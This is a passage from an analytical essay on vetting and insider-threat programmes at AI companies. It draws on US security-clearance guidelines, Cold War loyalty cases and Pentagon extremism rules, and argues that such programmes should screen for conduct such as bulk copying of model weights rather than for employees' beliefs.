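Shares in the company give staff a strong reason to follow its rules. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion when they go public. An engineer who is still waiting for most of her shares may lose them if the company dismisses her for a leak. This incentive weakens once she can sell, because she can then afford to resign on principle, which harms nobody, or to leak and lose her job. Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to give up his OpenAI equity shows that conviction can outweigh the money even before then.

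AI employees who lose faith in their company have less reason to betray it if they can leave for one they believe in, and changing jobs is easier in AI than in most government work. A researcher who loses faith in OpenAI may have an offer from Anthropic within weeks, while a CIA analyst who objects to the agency's policies has no equivalent American agency to join. California, where most of the leading AI companies are, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

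But every researcher who changes companies also takes secrets along, at least in memory and sometimes on a drive. Easy job changes may therefore make belief-driven breaches rarer and career-driven ones more common. The two career cases in the table are consistent with this, but two cases are weak evidence.

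## What government security clearances ask about allegiance and foreign ties

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. The government worried that its staff might serve another state long before AI companies did, and it has spent about 80 years working out whom to trust with secrets. Since June 2017, all its agencies have used the same written rules, *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

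The rules for US security clearances show how experienced officials ask about loyalty and which questions they have stopped asking. But clearances don't stop every spy. Ana Montes held one while she spied for Cuba. An AI company that simply required clearances would also lose many of its researchers, because with rare exceptions only US citizens can get them.

### How officials decide

An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, travel, debts and foreign contacts. Knowingly lying on it is a crime. Investigators check her answers and talk to people who know her. A trained official called an adjudicator then compares the results with 13 guidelines, lettered A to M. The first three cover allegiance and foreign ties. The others cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information,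 outside activities and computer use.

Each guideline states the concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. Under the guideline on money, for example, unpaid debts may disqualify an applicant, but they count for less if she lost her job or fell ill and then dealt with the debts responsibly.

The adjudicator has to judge the whole person, weighing favourable and unfavourable information rather than adding up points. Nine factors guide the decision, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it and whether someone could use it to put pressure on them. A concern under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, and so can several small problems that form a pattern.

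Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, because an agency may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the country's interests. A criminal court does the opposite and gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Suppose an official thinks that clearing a future spy does 100 times as much harm as turning away a loyal applicant, and let p be the chance that this applicant will spy. Refusal does less harm on average if

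p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1, which gives p > 1/101, or about 1%

The figure of 100 is made up, but any large number has the same effect. An official who follows this rule will turn away many people who would almost certainly have been loyal.

She can also approve someone with a warning, or recommend an exception if particular safeguards would keep the risk under control. When a problem comes up with someone who already has a clearance, she considers whether they reported it themselves and answered questions truthfully. Someone who reports an awkward contact is therefore usually better off than someone who hides it, and the system depends on people believing this.

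### Guideline A: allegiance

ODNI says "there is no positive test for allegiance," so adjudicators look for signs of its absence. The clearest sign is taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States. Adjudicators also look for association or sympathy with people who attempt such acts, or with people or organisations that use violence or other illegal means to overthrow or influence a government, stop officials from doing their jobs, take revenge for wrongs they blame on the government, or deprive others of their rights.

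Four things can mitigate the concern. The person may have left a group when she learned that its aims were unlawful. Her involvement may have been legal and humanitarian. It may have been brief and due to curiosity or academic interest. Or it may have happened so long ago, or in such unusual circumstances, that it casts no doubt on her now.

A person can therefore despise the president, oppose every war and campaign to abolish the CIA without raising a concern, as long as she and her associates keep to lawful means. Henderson (2019), who writes about clearances for applicants, says the guideline concerns unlawful speech and action, and that most of what people would call a question of allegiance falls under Guidelines B and C. But the guideline also covers sympathy, which is a state of mind, and the 2017 text added "placing the welfare or interests of another country above those of the United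 States" as a sign of disloyalty. Henderson thinks this clause is so broad that it belongs under Guideline C.

Hardly any of the beliefs that might lead an AI employee to leak would matter under Guideline A, on allegiance. An engineer can think that model weights should be public, that her company is reckless or that a chatbot can suffer without opposing the United States. One who wants China to have the weights as a counterweight comes closer to raising a concern, and she would clearly raise one if she advocated spying to get them there. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers more of the acts that companies fear, including releasing an employer's proprietary information and breaking a written commitment to an employer. Someone who leaked a document from her last company would have to explain it, whatever her reason.

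Guideline A rightly does not disqualify people for scorning American policy, as Montes did. Her secret meetings with Cuban intelligence officers would have disqualified her, but clearance investigators didn't know about them.

### Guideline B: foreign influence

Under Guideline B, ties abroad are a concern if they divide a person's allegiance or if someone could use them to manipulate, tempt or coerce her. The guideline covers an engineer who wants to help a foreign government, and also one who hates that government but has parents within its reach.

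The conditions that may disqualify someone include:

- contact with a relative, friend or colleague who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad, if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation
- a connection to a foreign person, group or country that might make her want to pass it protected information
- a failure to report such a connection when the rules require it
- large business, financial or property interests abroad
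- unauthorised association with anyone she knows or suspects to work for a foreign intelligence service
- signs that people from a foreign country are trying to make her more vulnerable.

Guideline B doesn't list the applicant's place of birth as a concern. Owning half of a company in Moscow raises a concern even for a woman born in Ohio, while a naturalised citizen whose whole family has moved to the US may raise none. ODNI also prohibits discrimination based on national origin in clearance decisions.

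Adjudicators do consider which country a tie leads to, especially whether that country is known to target Americans for their secrets, so national origin still matters indirectly. Most people with parents in China were born there, so Chinese Americans will have to answer questions under Guideline B far more often than the grandchildren of Norwegians, even if every official applies the rules fairly. Unlike a ban, the process lets each of them respond to the concerns.

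Several facts can help an applicant with foreign ties. Her relative's position and country may make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between foreign interests and those of the United States. Her contact with a foreigner may be too casual and rare to matter. She may have promptly reported any foreign approaches. Or her ties in the United States may be so deep and long-standing that an official can expect her to put its interests first.

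Linwei Ding, who hid his Chinese business ties from Google, would have failed on several of these points. But he began copying files before he received the first job offer, so even if he had reported the offer, it would have been too late to prevent the theft.

### Guideline C: foreign preference

Before 2017 the government treated dual nationals much more harshly. Under the 2005 rules, exercising any right of foreign citizenship, such as using a foreign passport, could disqualify a person. ClearanceJobs (2017), a site for people with clearances, called the rewrite of Guideline C the only major change after eight years of review.

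Under the current rules, holding a second citizenship, using the rights that come with it or applying for another one isn't disqualifying by itself. To deny a clearance on these grounds, an official needs objective evidence that the conduct conflicts with American national interests or that the person tried to conceal it. Applying for foreign citizenship is still on the list of possible concerns, which seems inconsistent with that rule, but the list only names things for an official to look into.

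The other items on the list are actions, including hiding a foreign passport from security officials, entering or leaving the United States without a US passport, seeking a post in a foreign government or army, and serving foreign interests that conflict with US security. The list also includes using foreign citizenship to protect money abroad in violation of US law, and declaring an intention to give up US citizenship.

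A second citizenship is less of a concern if the person has it only through birth or her parents and shows no preference for that country. It is also less of a concern if she used its privileges before she became a US citizen, if the country poses little risk, or if the citizenship conflicts with US security but she is willing to renounce it. Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee who offered secrets in the hope of foreign citizenship, fits the concern about preference exactly. He already had a clearance and was very unlikely to report that he was seeking another citizenship.

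### Which guidelines decide real cases

The Defense Department publishes anonymized decisions in cases where contractors' employees contest the denial or loss of a clearance. There seems to be no official count by guideline, but debts and unpaid taxes clearly account for the largest group of cases. Foreign influence comes up regularly, usually because of relatives abroad. Foreign preference comes up much less often, and allegiance almost never.

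The published cases suggest that questions about allegiance rarely separate one applicant from another. They don't show that disloyal applicants are almost unknown. People who want to overthrow the government seldom apply to work for it, but those who do won't volunteer the fact, and the published cases leave out the intelligence agencies, which decide about their own staff.

### A naturalised researcher with an offer from Moscow

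A hypothetical AI researcher was born in Novosibirsk, came to the United States 15 years ago and is now a citizen. She has kept her Russian passport, phones her parents in Siberia every week and has just received an offer from a state-backed laboratory in Moscow. A contractor wants to put her on a classified project.

| Fact | What could count against her | What could count for her |
|---|---|---|
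| Parents in Russia | Close relatives whom a hostile service could threaten | A husband, children and a home in the United States |
| Russian passport | Hiding it, or travelling to and from the United States on it alone | She is Russian by birth and has declared the passport |
| Offer from the laboratory | A possible attempt to recruit her; worse if she negotiates in secret | She reports the offer at once and declines it |

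The passport matters least. If she has declared it and travels correctly, Guideline C gives an official little reason to refuse her.

Her parents are a harder problem, because a weekly call isn't casual contact and she can't change where they live. An official would have to decide whether her life in the United States outweighs the danger that someone could use them to pressure her. Two careful officials could reach different conclusions, and because doubt counts against her, even an official who likes her may refuse the clearance.

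How officials view the job offer depends on what she does about it, since she cannot stop a foreign laboratory from writing to her. If she reports the letter, she shows that she follows the rules even when it is awkward. If she discusses salary for three months and tells nobody, she has concealed a foreign connection, sought work that may serve a rival state and given officials reason to doubt her honesty. They would very probably refuse her a clearance, and they could do so without deciding whether she is loyal to Russia.

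If her parents lived in Toronto and the laboratory were in Montreal, few officials would hesitate to clear her, even though she would still be a naturalised citizen with a second passport and a foreign job offer.

### When officials judged opinions

The government has at times looked beyond acts and ties. In March 1947 President Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which set up boards to examine the loyalty of civilian federal employees. A board could dismiss an employee if it found reasonable grounds to believe she was disloyal. Evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any organisation the attorney general had listed as subversive. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty.

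Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee in Washington, lost her job because of statements by informants. Neither she nor the officials who judged her ever learned who they were. At her hearing, one official asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about separating donated blood by race. The officials apparently treated her views on segregation as evidence of whether she was a Communist. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1951, which let her dismissal stand.

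By the usual count, the boards dismissed or rejected about 560 of the more than four million people the government checked. Thousands more resigned or withdrew their applications during an investigation. The chairman of the programme's review board told senators in 1950 that it had found no cases of espionage. Civil servants learned from the programme that they could lose their jobs over a magazine subscription or a friend's politics. Defenders could say that it also deterred spies from applying, which nobody can disprove.

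President Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which extended the test from loyalty to general reliability. Officials had to find that employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and the fairness of this test has depended mostly on what officials were willing to count as a doubt. The order listed "sexual perversion" as a ground for concern, and agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay men and lesbians. ODNI still cites the order, in amended form, among the authorities for today's rules, which keep almost the same test but forbid officials to infer anything adverse from sexual orientation alone.

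J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, lost his clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's case against him included his Communist friends and relatives, most of whom the Army had known about when it cleared him in 1943. It also included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, advice the government had asked him to give. A three-member board called him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day or so before the clearance would have expired anyway. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it heard.

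Part of the case did rest on conduct. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers about an approach made through a friend on behalf of the Soviets. That would be a serious matter under Guideline E today, and a fair hearing could have dealt with it on its own. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules, but she did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. Her department, which inherited the commission's nuclear work, now judges its own staff by the 2017 guidelines, according to a rule it published.

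Theodore Hall, who really had given the Soviets secrets from Los Alamos, was doing medical research in New York while the board questioned Oppenheimer.

### What a private company could copy

An AI company lacks most of what makes a security clearance useful. A commercial background check covers court records, degrees and past employers, but not the files of the FBI or the intelligence agencies, where a link to a foreign intelligence service would most likely appear. The company can dismiss someone who lies on its application forms, but it can't prosecute her as the government can. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

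The company has no appeals system either, and the government created its own only after an abuse. In 1953 William Greene, a manager at a company that built equipment for the Navy, lost his clearance and then his job because of statements by people he was never allowed to question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. The next year Eisenhower gave contractors' employees the right to written reasons and a hearing, and the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) continues that system. Judges still rarely question the substance of a clearance decision, but an engineer in Greene's position today can at least learn the case against her and answer it. An AI company can dismiss a researcher without a hearing. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026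 still disagree publicly about the reasons.

Discrimination law restricts companies further. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company can't reject applicants because they come from China. A separate immigration law forbids employers to prefer citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas have less protection under that law, but a policy aimed at visa holders from one country would still raise the issue of national-origin discrimination.

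The 1964 act makes an exception for jobs that carry a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order. A company's own security policy doesn't qualify, however strict, and a voluntary arrangement with the government may not either. Citing export rules to justify not hiring someone is also legally risky. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly claimed that export law required this. SpaceX contested the suit, and the department dropped it in 2025.

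A company in California would have particular trouble copying Guideline A, because state law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Guideline A is rarely the deciding factor, so the company would lose little by leaving it out. Any company can adopt the more useful parts. It can list the foreign ties it wants employees to report and the circumstances that make those ties harmless. It can count prompt reporting in an employee's favour. It can also move an employee off one sensitive project instead of dismissing her, and let someone outside her management chain hear her objections.

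### Vetting by level of access

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, and Schnabel set out a scheme of this kind in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026. They start from an old export rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor firms handle this with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what and include staff screening. The arms-export rules already let some firms give foreign nationals access after checking them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties.

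Khawam and Schnabel propose basing the checks on how much harm a person could do with their access. For most employees, a company would check only immigration status and government watch lists. It would review the foreign contacts of those who use unreleased models or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. For the few who could move raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards, the company could adapt the clearance guidelines on foreign influence, foreign preference and money, using a detailed questionnaire and repeated checks.

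As part of the scheme, Khawam and Schnabel also want companies to log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model might produce controlled weapons information in answer to a question. Other industries don't need this measure, since a stored blueprint always contains the same information and a firm can simply log who opens it.

Even under Khawam and Schnabel's plan, some work would still require an export licence, with a separate application for each foreign employee, who would have to stay away from the controlled material until a decision came. Exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not of China. For arms technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies might have to keep these employees off some weapons-related tests, but not away from advanced models in general.

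### What the government has done

The administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but they dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to Just Security, which cites reporting by The Information.

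Three days later, the White House issued the closest thing to a government vetting scheme for AI staff. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the agencies don't have to offer it.

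On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models. DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for all customers because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Its own foreign staff also lost access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but it could impose a similar one on any company's next model.

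Pressure for more scrutiny grew in October, after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan. Amy Kremer of Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American technology "from foreign threats" (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, 2026). At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must take responsibility for the leading companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

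Before any arrest, others had already proposed government help with personnel security. The think tank Institute for Progress (2025) wanted officials to help the most advanced AI data centres screen their personnel. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems from the strongest state attackers.

### Objections to vetting AI staff

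The most common objection is that suspicion drives away people a company needs. Noahpinion argues in *America is still beating China in the AI race* that pushing Chinese researchers out could squander the American lead. This is a strong argument against banning Chinese researchers, but a weaker one against a questionnaire for the few dozen people at a company who can copy the model weights. However, researchers who remember the China Initiative may not trust officials to question only those few dozen.

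The Pentagon would also struggle to find enough analysts to vet thousands of AI engineers in addition to the researchers it funds. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had two people to monitor 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, and now plans to automate much of the work. University representatives told Military Times that earlier AI-assisted reviews had drawn false conclusions about collaborations with China. David Cattler, who used to run the agency that screens people for clearances, considers such tools very useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

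In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a job applicant must generally tell her, get her written permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see counter-intelligence assessments of themselves. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs.

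Lyons has a point, since a real agent who read the assessment would learn what investigators knew. But an engineer who lost her job over such a recommendation would, much like Bailey and Greene, be unable to answer evidence she had never seen. She might be worse off than someone refused a clearance, because the decision would officially be her employer's and the government's review procedures might not apply. The government may also be in a dispute with the company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic early in 2026. Under the June memorandum, the Pentagon could be advising Anthropic on whom to trust. An independent reviewer with a clearance could reduce these dangers by examining the evidence and hearing the engineer's side.

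A vetting scheme built on export rules would also miss some of the people it is meant to catch. Those rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a company that vetted only foreign persons would have missed Ding and Alfozan, who were both permanent residents. It would also miss every American citizen, including one who would copy the weights because she thinks they belong to everyone.

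A company can close that gap by vetting everyone who can copy the weights, regardless of citizenship. It would then have a much better defense against a discrimination claim, because it would ask engineers from Ohio and Shanghai the same questions about undeclared jobs and foreign investors.

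## Screening for conduct without policing belief

A company that vets everyone who can copy its model weights still has to decide what counts as a warning sign. The opinions that weights should be public or that the company is reckless are too common to help identify the very few employees who will steal or sabotage anything. They are still an obvious thing to screen for, because people who hold them often say so, while people planning a theft usually keep quiet.

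### Why belief is a poor signal

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom will one day commit a serious breach. It has a test that catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

5 × 0.80 = 4 offenders flagged

4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250 innocent people flagged

4 ÷ 254 ≈ 1.6% of those flagged are offenders

More than 98% of the people the test flags are innocent, even though the test seems accurate, because the company has 999 innocent employees for every offender. For half of the flagged people to be offenders, the test could wrongly flag only four of the 4,995 innocent employees, or about one in 1,250.

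The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did a similar calculation for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. On a generous assumption about accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 loyal people.

Flagging a common opinion does worse than the test. Katja Grace's survey suggests that fear of human extinction from AI is common among researchers. If 40% of this company's staff share that fear, the company would flag 2,000 people. Even if all five offenders held it, only one flagged person in 400 would be an offender, compared with one in 64 for the test. The five are also unlikely to share one belief, since one may want open models and another a better job abroad. If just two of them fear extinction, 2 of the 2,000 flagged people would be offenders,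 the same rate the company would expect from picking staff at random.

Screening for a rare opinion instead of a common one could, in theory, raise the share of flagged employees who are offenders. If one of five offenders is among the 50 employees who think the company's model is sentient, 2% of those flagged are offenders. But the company would miss the other four offenders, and it would have to ask everyone about their beliefs to find the 50.

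Staff would also soon learn which answers cause trouble. If half of the 2,000 people who fear extinction stop saying so, and the five offenders are among them, the company flags 1,000 people and catches none of the offenders. People censor themselves when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, even though reading them was legal. At an AI company, the same caution would silence people who might have pointed out a real danger, and colleagues could not challenge views that people kept to themselves.

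### A programme based on conduct

Government guidance on insiders concentrates on what people do. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides the work into defining, detecting, assessing and managing the threat, and bases assessments on behaviour. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps US agencies protect classified information, has 26 minimum standards for their insider threat programmes. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises businesses as well as government. All three write for many kinds of organisation, so an AI company has to adapt their advice.

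The first step is to write down what staff may not do. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* groups insider events by what the person did, beginning with the disclosure or theft of information. An AI company's list might include copying weights off approved servers, describing an unreleased training method to outsiders without permission, changing training data without review, switching off a monitoring tool and hiding a second job at a competitor. The list should be just as specific about what staff may do, such as criticising the company in public, signing an open letter or reporting to a regulator. Researchers who work with outside evaluators need to know which details they can share, through which channel and with whose approval. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 have asked the company for rules of this kind.

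The company also has to decide which jobs need the closest attention. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* (2023) recommends assessing the risk of each role. A recruiter who has no access to the training cluster can't copy the weights, whatever she believes, so the company wastes effort if it watches her as closely as the engineers who run the cluster.

Monitoring makes sense only after that. The table lists four signs worth watching for, each with an innocent explanation and something similar that a company should ignore.

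| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual access | An engineer opens weights that none of her tasks require | A colleague asked for help | Reading essays in favour of open models |
| Concealment | She pastes confidential text into new files under harmless names | Her usual way of taking notes | Using an encrypted app for private chats |
| Undeclared outside ties | She runs a start-up in the same field | She didn't know she had to declare it | Having parents or friends abroad |
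| Stated intent to break a rule | She tells a colleague she will send a file to a reporter tonight | A joke or a moment of anger | Arguing that the public ought to see the file |

Linwei Ding's copying, disguised notes and undeclared company would have matched the first three. Someone looking for patriotic opinions might have found nothing until he applied to a Chinese talent programme, more than a year after he began copying.

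A monitoring system turns such signs into triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when activity meets certain conditions. One trigger might fire when an account reads more than 50 gigabytes of weights in a day and no approved job is running. A thief who takes 49 gigabytes a day would stay below that limit and still have a one-terabyte model in three weeks, so a second trigger should track each account's total reads over several months.

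The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) tells agencies that the aim of their programmes is to detect anomalous behaviour, "not to monitor people". The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because detecting a strange download also means monitoring the person who made it. The guide's requirement that each data source and trigger have a rational connection to insider threats is a more useful safeguard. A trigger on bulk copying of weights would easily meet that requirement, but one on the phrase "model welfare" in staff chats would not.

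Stated intent is the hardest sign to judge because the only evidence is what someone has said. An engineer who argues at lunch that someone should leak a safety report is expressing an opinion, but if she says which file she will take and asks a colleague to help, she is planning a leak. In less clear cases, an assessor can ask whether the person has named a document, a recipient or a date, or has taken any step towards leaking. If not, it is better for a colleague to argue with her than for security to investigate her.

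### Assessing an alert

No single department should decide what an alert means. In January 2026 CISA published guidance on setting up a multidisciplinary team in four stages: plan, organise, execute and maintain (Infosecurity Magazine, *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*). The US task force wants the working group that builds a programme to include security, counter-intelligence, personnel and legal staff, and officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and whistleblower protection. Some programmes also bring in behavioural scientists.

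Each member can recognize a different kind of false alarm. A personnel officer may know that the engineer changed teams last week, and her technical lead may know that the new job involves large files. The whistleblower official matters most in cases of belief, because an employee preparing a lawful complaint can look just like a thief. Both may open documents they don't normally need, keep quiet about it and contact someone outside the company. If the team treats the employee as a suspect, it may unintentionally retaliate against her for making a protected report. The task force asks agencies to guard against this and to teach staff the difference between lawful disclosure and leaking.

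A second check also improves the odds. Suppose the team reviews the 254 people flagged earlier using new evidence, and this review has the same accuracy as the test, catching 80% of offenders and wrongly keeping 5% of innocent people. On average:

| | Offenders still under review | Innocent people still under review | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Second check | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |
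| Third check | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

By the third check, most of the remaining people are offenders, but the checks have missed nearly half of the original five. The improvement also requires each check to use independent evidence. If the first alert went off because an engineer works at night, reviewers learn nothing new by finding her hours suspicious too. Her opinions are especially likely to mislead them at this stage, because an old post about AI risk can look like a motive once she is a suspect, even though thousands of colleagues wrote similar posts and never set off an alert.

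### Responding, recording and reviewing

When only 1.6% of the people who set off an alert are offenders, dismissing all of them would remove more than 60 innocent people for each offender. Talking to all of them would take one person a few weeks. Asking "You opened these files on Tuesday, can you tell me why?" will settle most alerts and take ten minutes of an innocent engineer's time. If an engineer's answer doesn't make sense, the company can narrow her access for a fixed period or move her to other work while it investigates. If she is copying the model weights at that moment, the company should cut off her access first and talk to her afterwards.

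The mild response also has a security purpose. *Secure your team*, guidance from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), advises organisations to notice signs early and de-escalate. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, 2015) describes how a vulnerable person under stress may begin to behave worryingly, and how a clumsy response from the organisation can push them further towards a hostile act. An employee who already suspects that her company punishes dissent would take an interrogation about a harmless file as proof. Reduced access can also feel like punishment, because a researcher can't do her job without the newest models, so the restriction needs an end date and a written reason.

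Records make it possible to check the programme. The US task force asks agencies to document each case and resolve it promptly, and says that several agencies have supervisors, peers or outsiders review the work of their monitoring analysts. The analysts need this review because they are also insiders, with unusual access to other people's secrets. The company should also delete the file on a false alarm after a set period. Otherwise 250 innocent people will still have a security record, and the next manager who sees one may assume the suspicion was justified.

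An employee needs to be able to answer the case against her before someone outside her management who can restore her access. The company may have to withhold some evidence. The task force advises agencies to limit knowledge of their monitoring plan to a few people, since anyone who knew the 50-gigabyte limit could stay under it. It also wants programmes to be as open with staff as operations allow. A company can do both by telling everyone which kinds of conduct it monitors while keeping the exact thresholds secret. At an appeal, it can tell the engineer which files she opened and when, which she already knows, without revealing how it detected this.

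### How good the evidence is

The best evidence for watching conduct comes from reviews of known cases, which NZSIS says reveal a common set of observable behaviours. A 2013 study by NPSA's predecessor linked more than 120 British insider cases to weaknesses in how the organisations managed staff and security, and ideology was the main motive in about a fifth. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have found that many insiders who steal trade secrets take them within about a month of resigning, which gives a company a definite period to watch. CISA added material on employees who leave on bad terms when it revised its guide in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

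These studies begin with people who did something wrong, so they can't show how often innocent people behave the same way. If 90% of thieves had complained about their managers, that would help identify thieves only if far fewer honest employees complained. The studies also include only insiders who were caught. The task force has assessed more than 97 US departments and agencies against its own minimum standards, but an agency can meet every standard without preventing any leaks. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of similar organisations with and without such a programme.

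Individual cases suggest that warning signs are often easier to notice than to act on. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress his friends. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need and had told him to stop. Some didn't tell security officials everything they knew, and he kept his access. Screening for ideological leakers would probably have missed him, but a rule requiring supervisors to report the second incident might have stopped him months earlier.

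Nathan Laatsch, who worked in an insider-threat division himself, is a harder case for conduct-based screening, which can catch only conduct that someone is able to see. He took notes by hand, so there was no download to trigger an alert, and as far as the public record shows, investigators found him only through his own email.

### The Pentagon's 2021 rule on extremism

The US Defense Department has tried to write a rule that separates conduct from belief for a very large workforce. After some veterans and serving troops took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review of extremism in the military. The department issued the revised rule, part of Instruction 1325.06, on 20 December that year.

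According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a commander has to decide whether an activity was extremist and whether the service member actively participated in it. Extremist activities include supporting terrorism, advocating unlawful violence for political ends, advocating widespread unlawful discrimination, and urging personnel to break the law or disobey lawful orders in order to disrupt the military. Active participation includes recruiting, fundraising and training.

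The department decided against a list of banned groups. Officials called the policy "group agnostic", and merely belonging to an extremist organisation would not technically break it, according to The Washington Times (2021). The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said the department was concerned with prohibited activity and had always distinguished thoughts from actions, according to an account carried by Joint Base San Antonio. This much is close to what an AI company would want, since the policy prohibits acts regardless of the group or cause behind them.

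Social media is the difficult case, and Defense One's *Click 'Like', Get Punished Under Pentagon's New Anti-Extremism Policy* (2021) says the department had never specifically regulated it before. The rule counts posting, sharing and "liking" extremist content as active participation if the person intends to promote or endorse it. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Extremism Instruction* (2022) calls this paragraph of the rule "somewhat muddled". A glossary entry quoted by The Internet Patrol says a like must imply or state endorsement, agreement or promotion. Kirby went further and told reporters that "the physical act of liking is, of course, advocating". A commander who follows Kirby hardly needs to ask about intent, but one who follows the glossary has to work out what a soldier meant by a like, and will probably look to the soldier's other opinions for a clue.

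A soldier can therefore belong to an extremist organisation without breaking the rule, but can break it by endorsing one of the organisation's posts. The rule also covers T-shirts, bumper stickers and tattoos that support extremist activities, as The Washington Times (2021) reported a week later. Although these are all literally acts, a like or a sticker does little besides express a view, so banning it restricts belief much more directly than banning fundraising does.

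FEDweek warned that service members could lose their clearances under the guideline on allegiance, and therefore their jobs, for something as minor as liking a post.

The department answers that a few extremists can do great harm in an armed force. In a report quoted by the Association of Defense Communities, it called extremist activity rare but said that it could have an outsized effect on morale and readiness. Officials said at the time that they knew of fewer than 100 substantiated cases in the previous year, in a force of about two million including reservists. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of that force would flag about 100,000 people. Courts also let the military restrict speech that other Americans are free to use. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged Black soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. An AI company has no comparable need for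 discipline, and it can't justify restricting an engineer's bumper stickers by citing a danger to troops in combat.

It is also unclear how well the rule worked. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the new text improved the definition. But in May 2022 the department still had no policy for identifying, counting and reporting cases across the services, so nobody could tell whether commanders were applying the two questions consistently.

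An AI company could keep the Pentagon's two questions but leave out likes, clothing and stickers. Its list would cover urging a particular colleague to copy a particular file, offering to pass the file on, or paying someone to take it. Liking a post that says "free the weights" would not count.

### What the law protects

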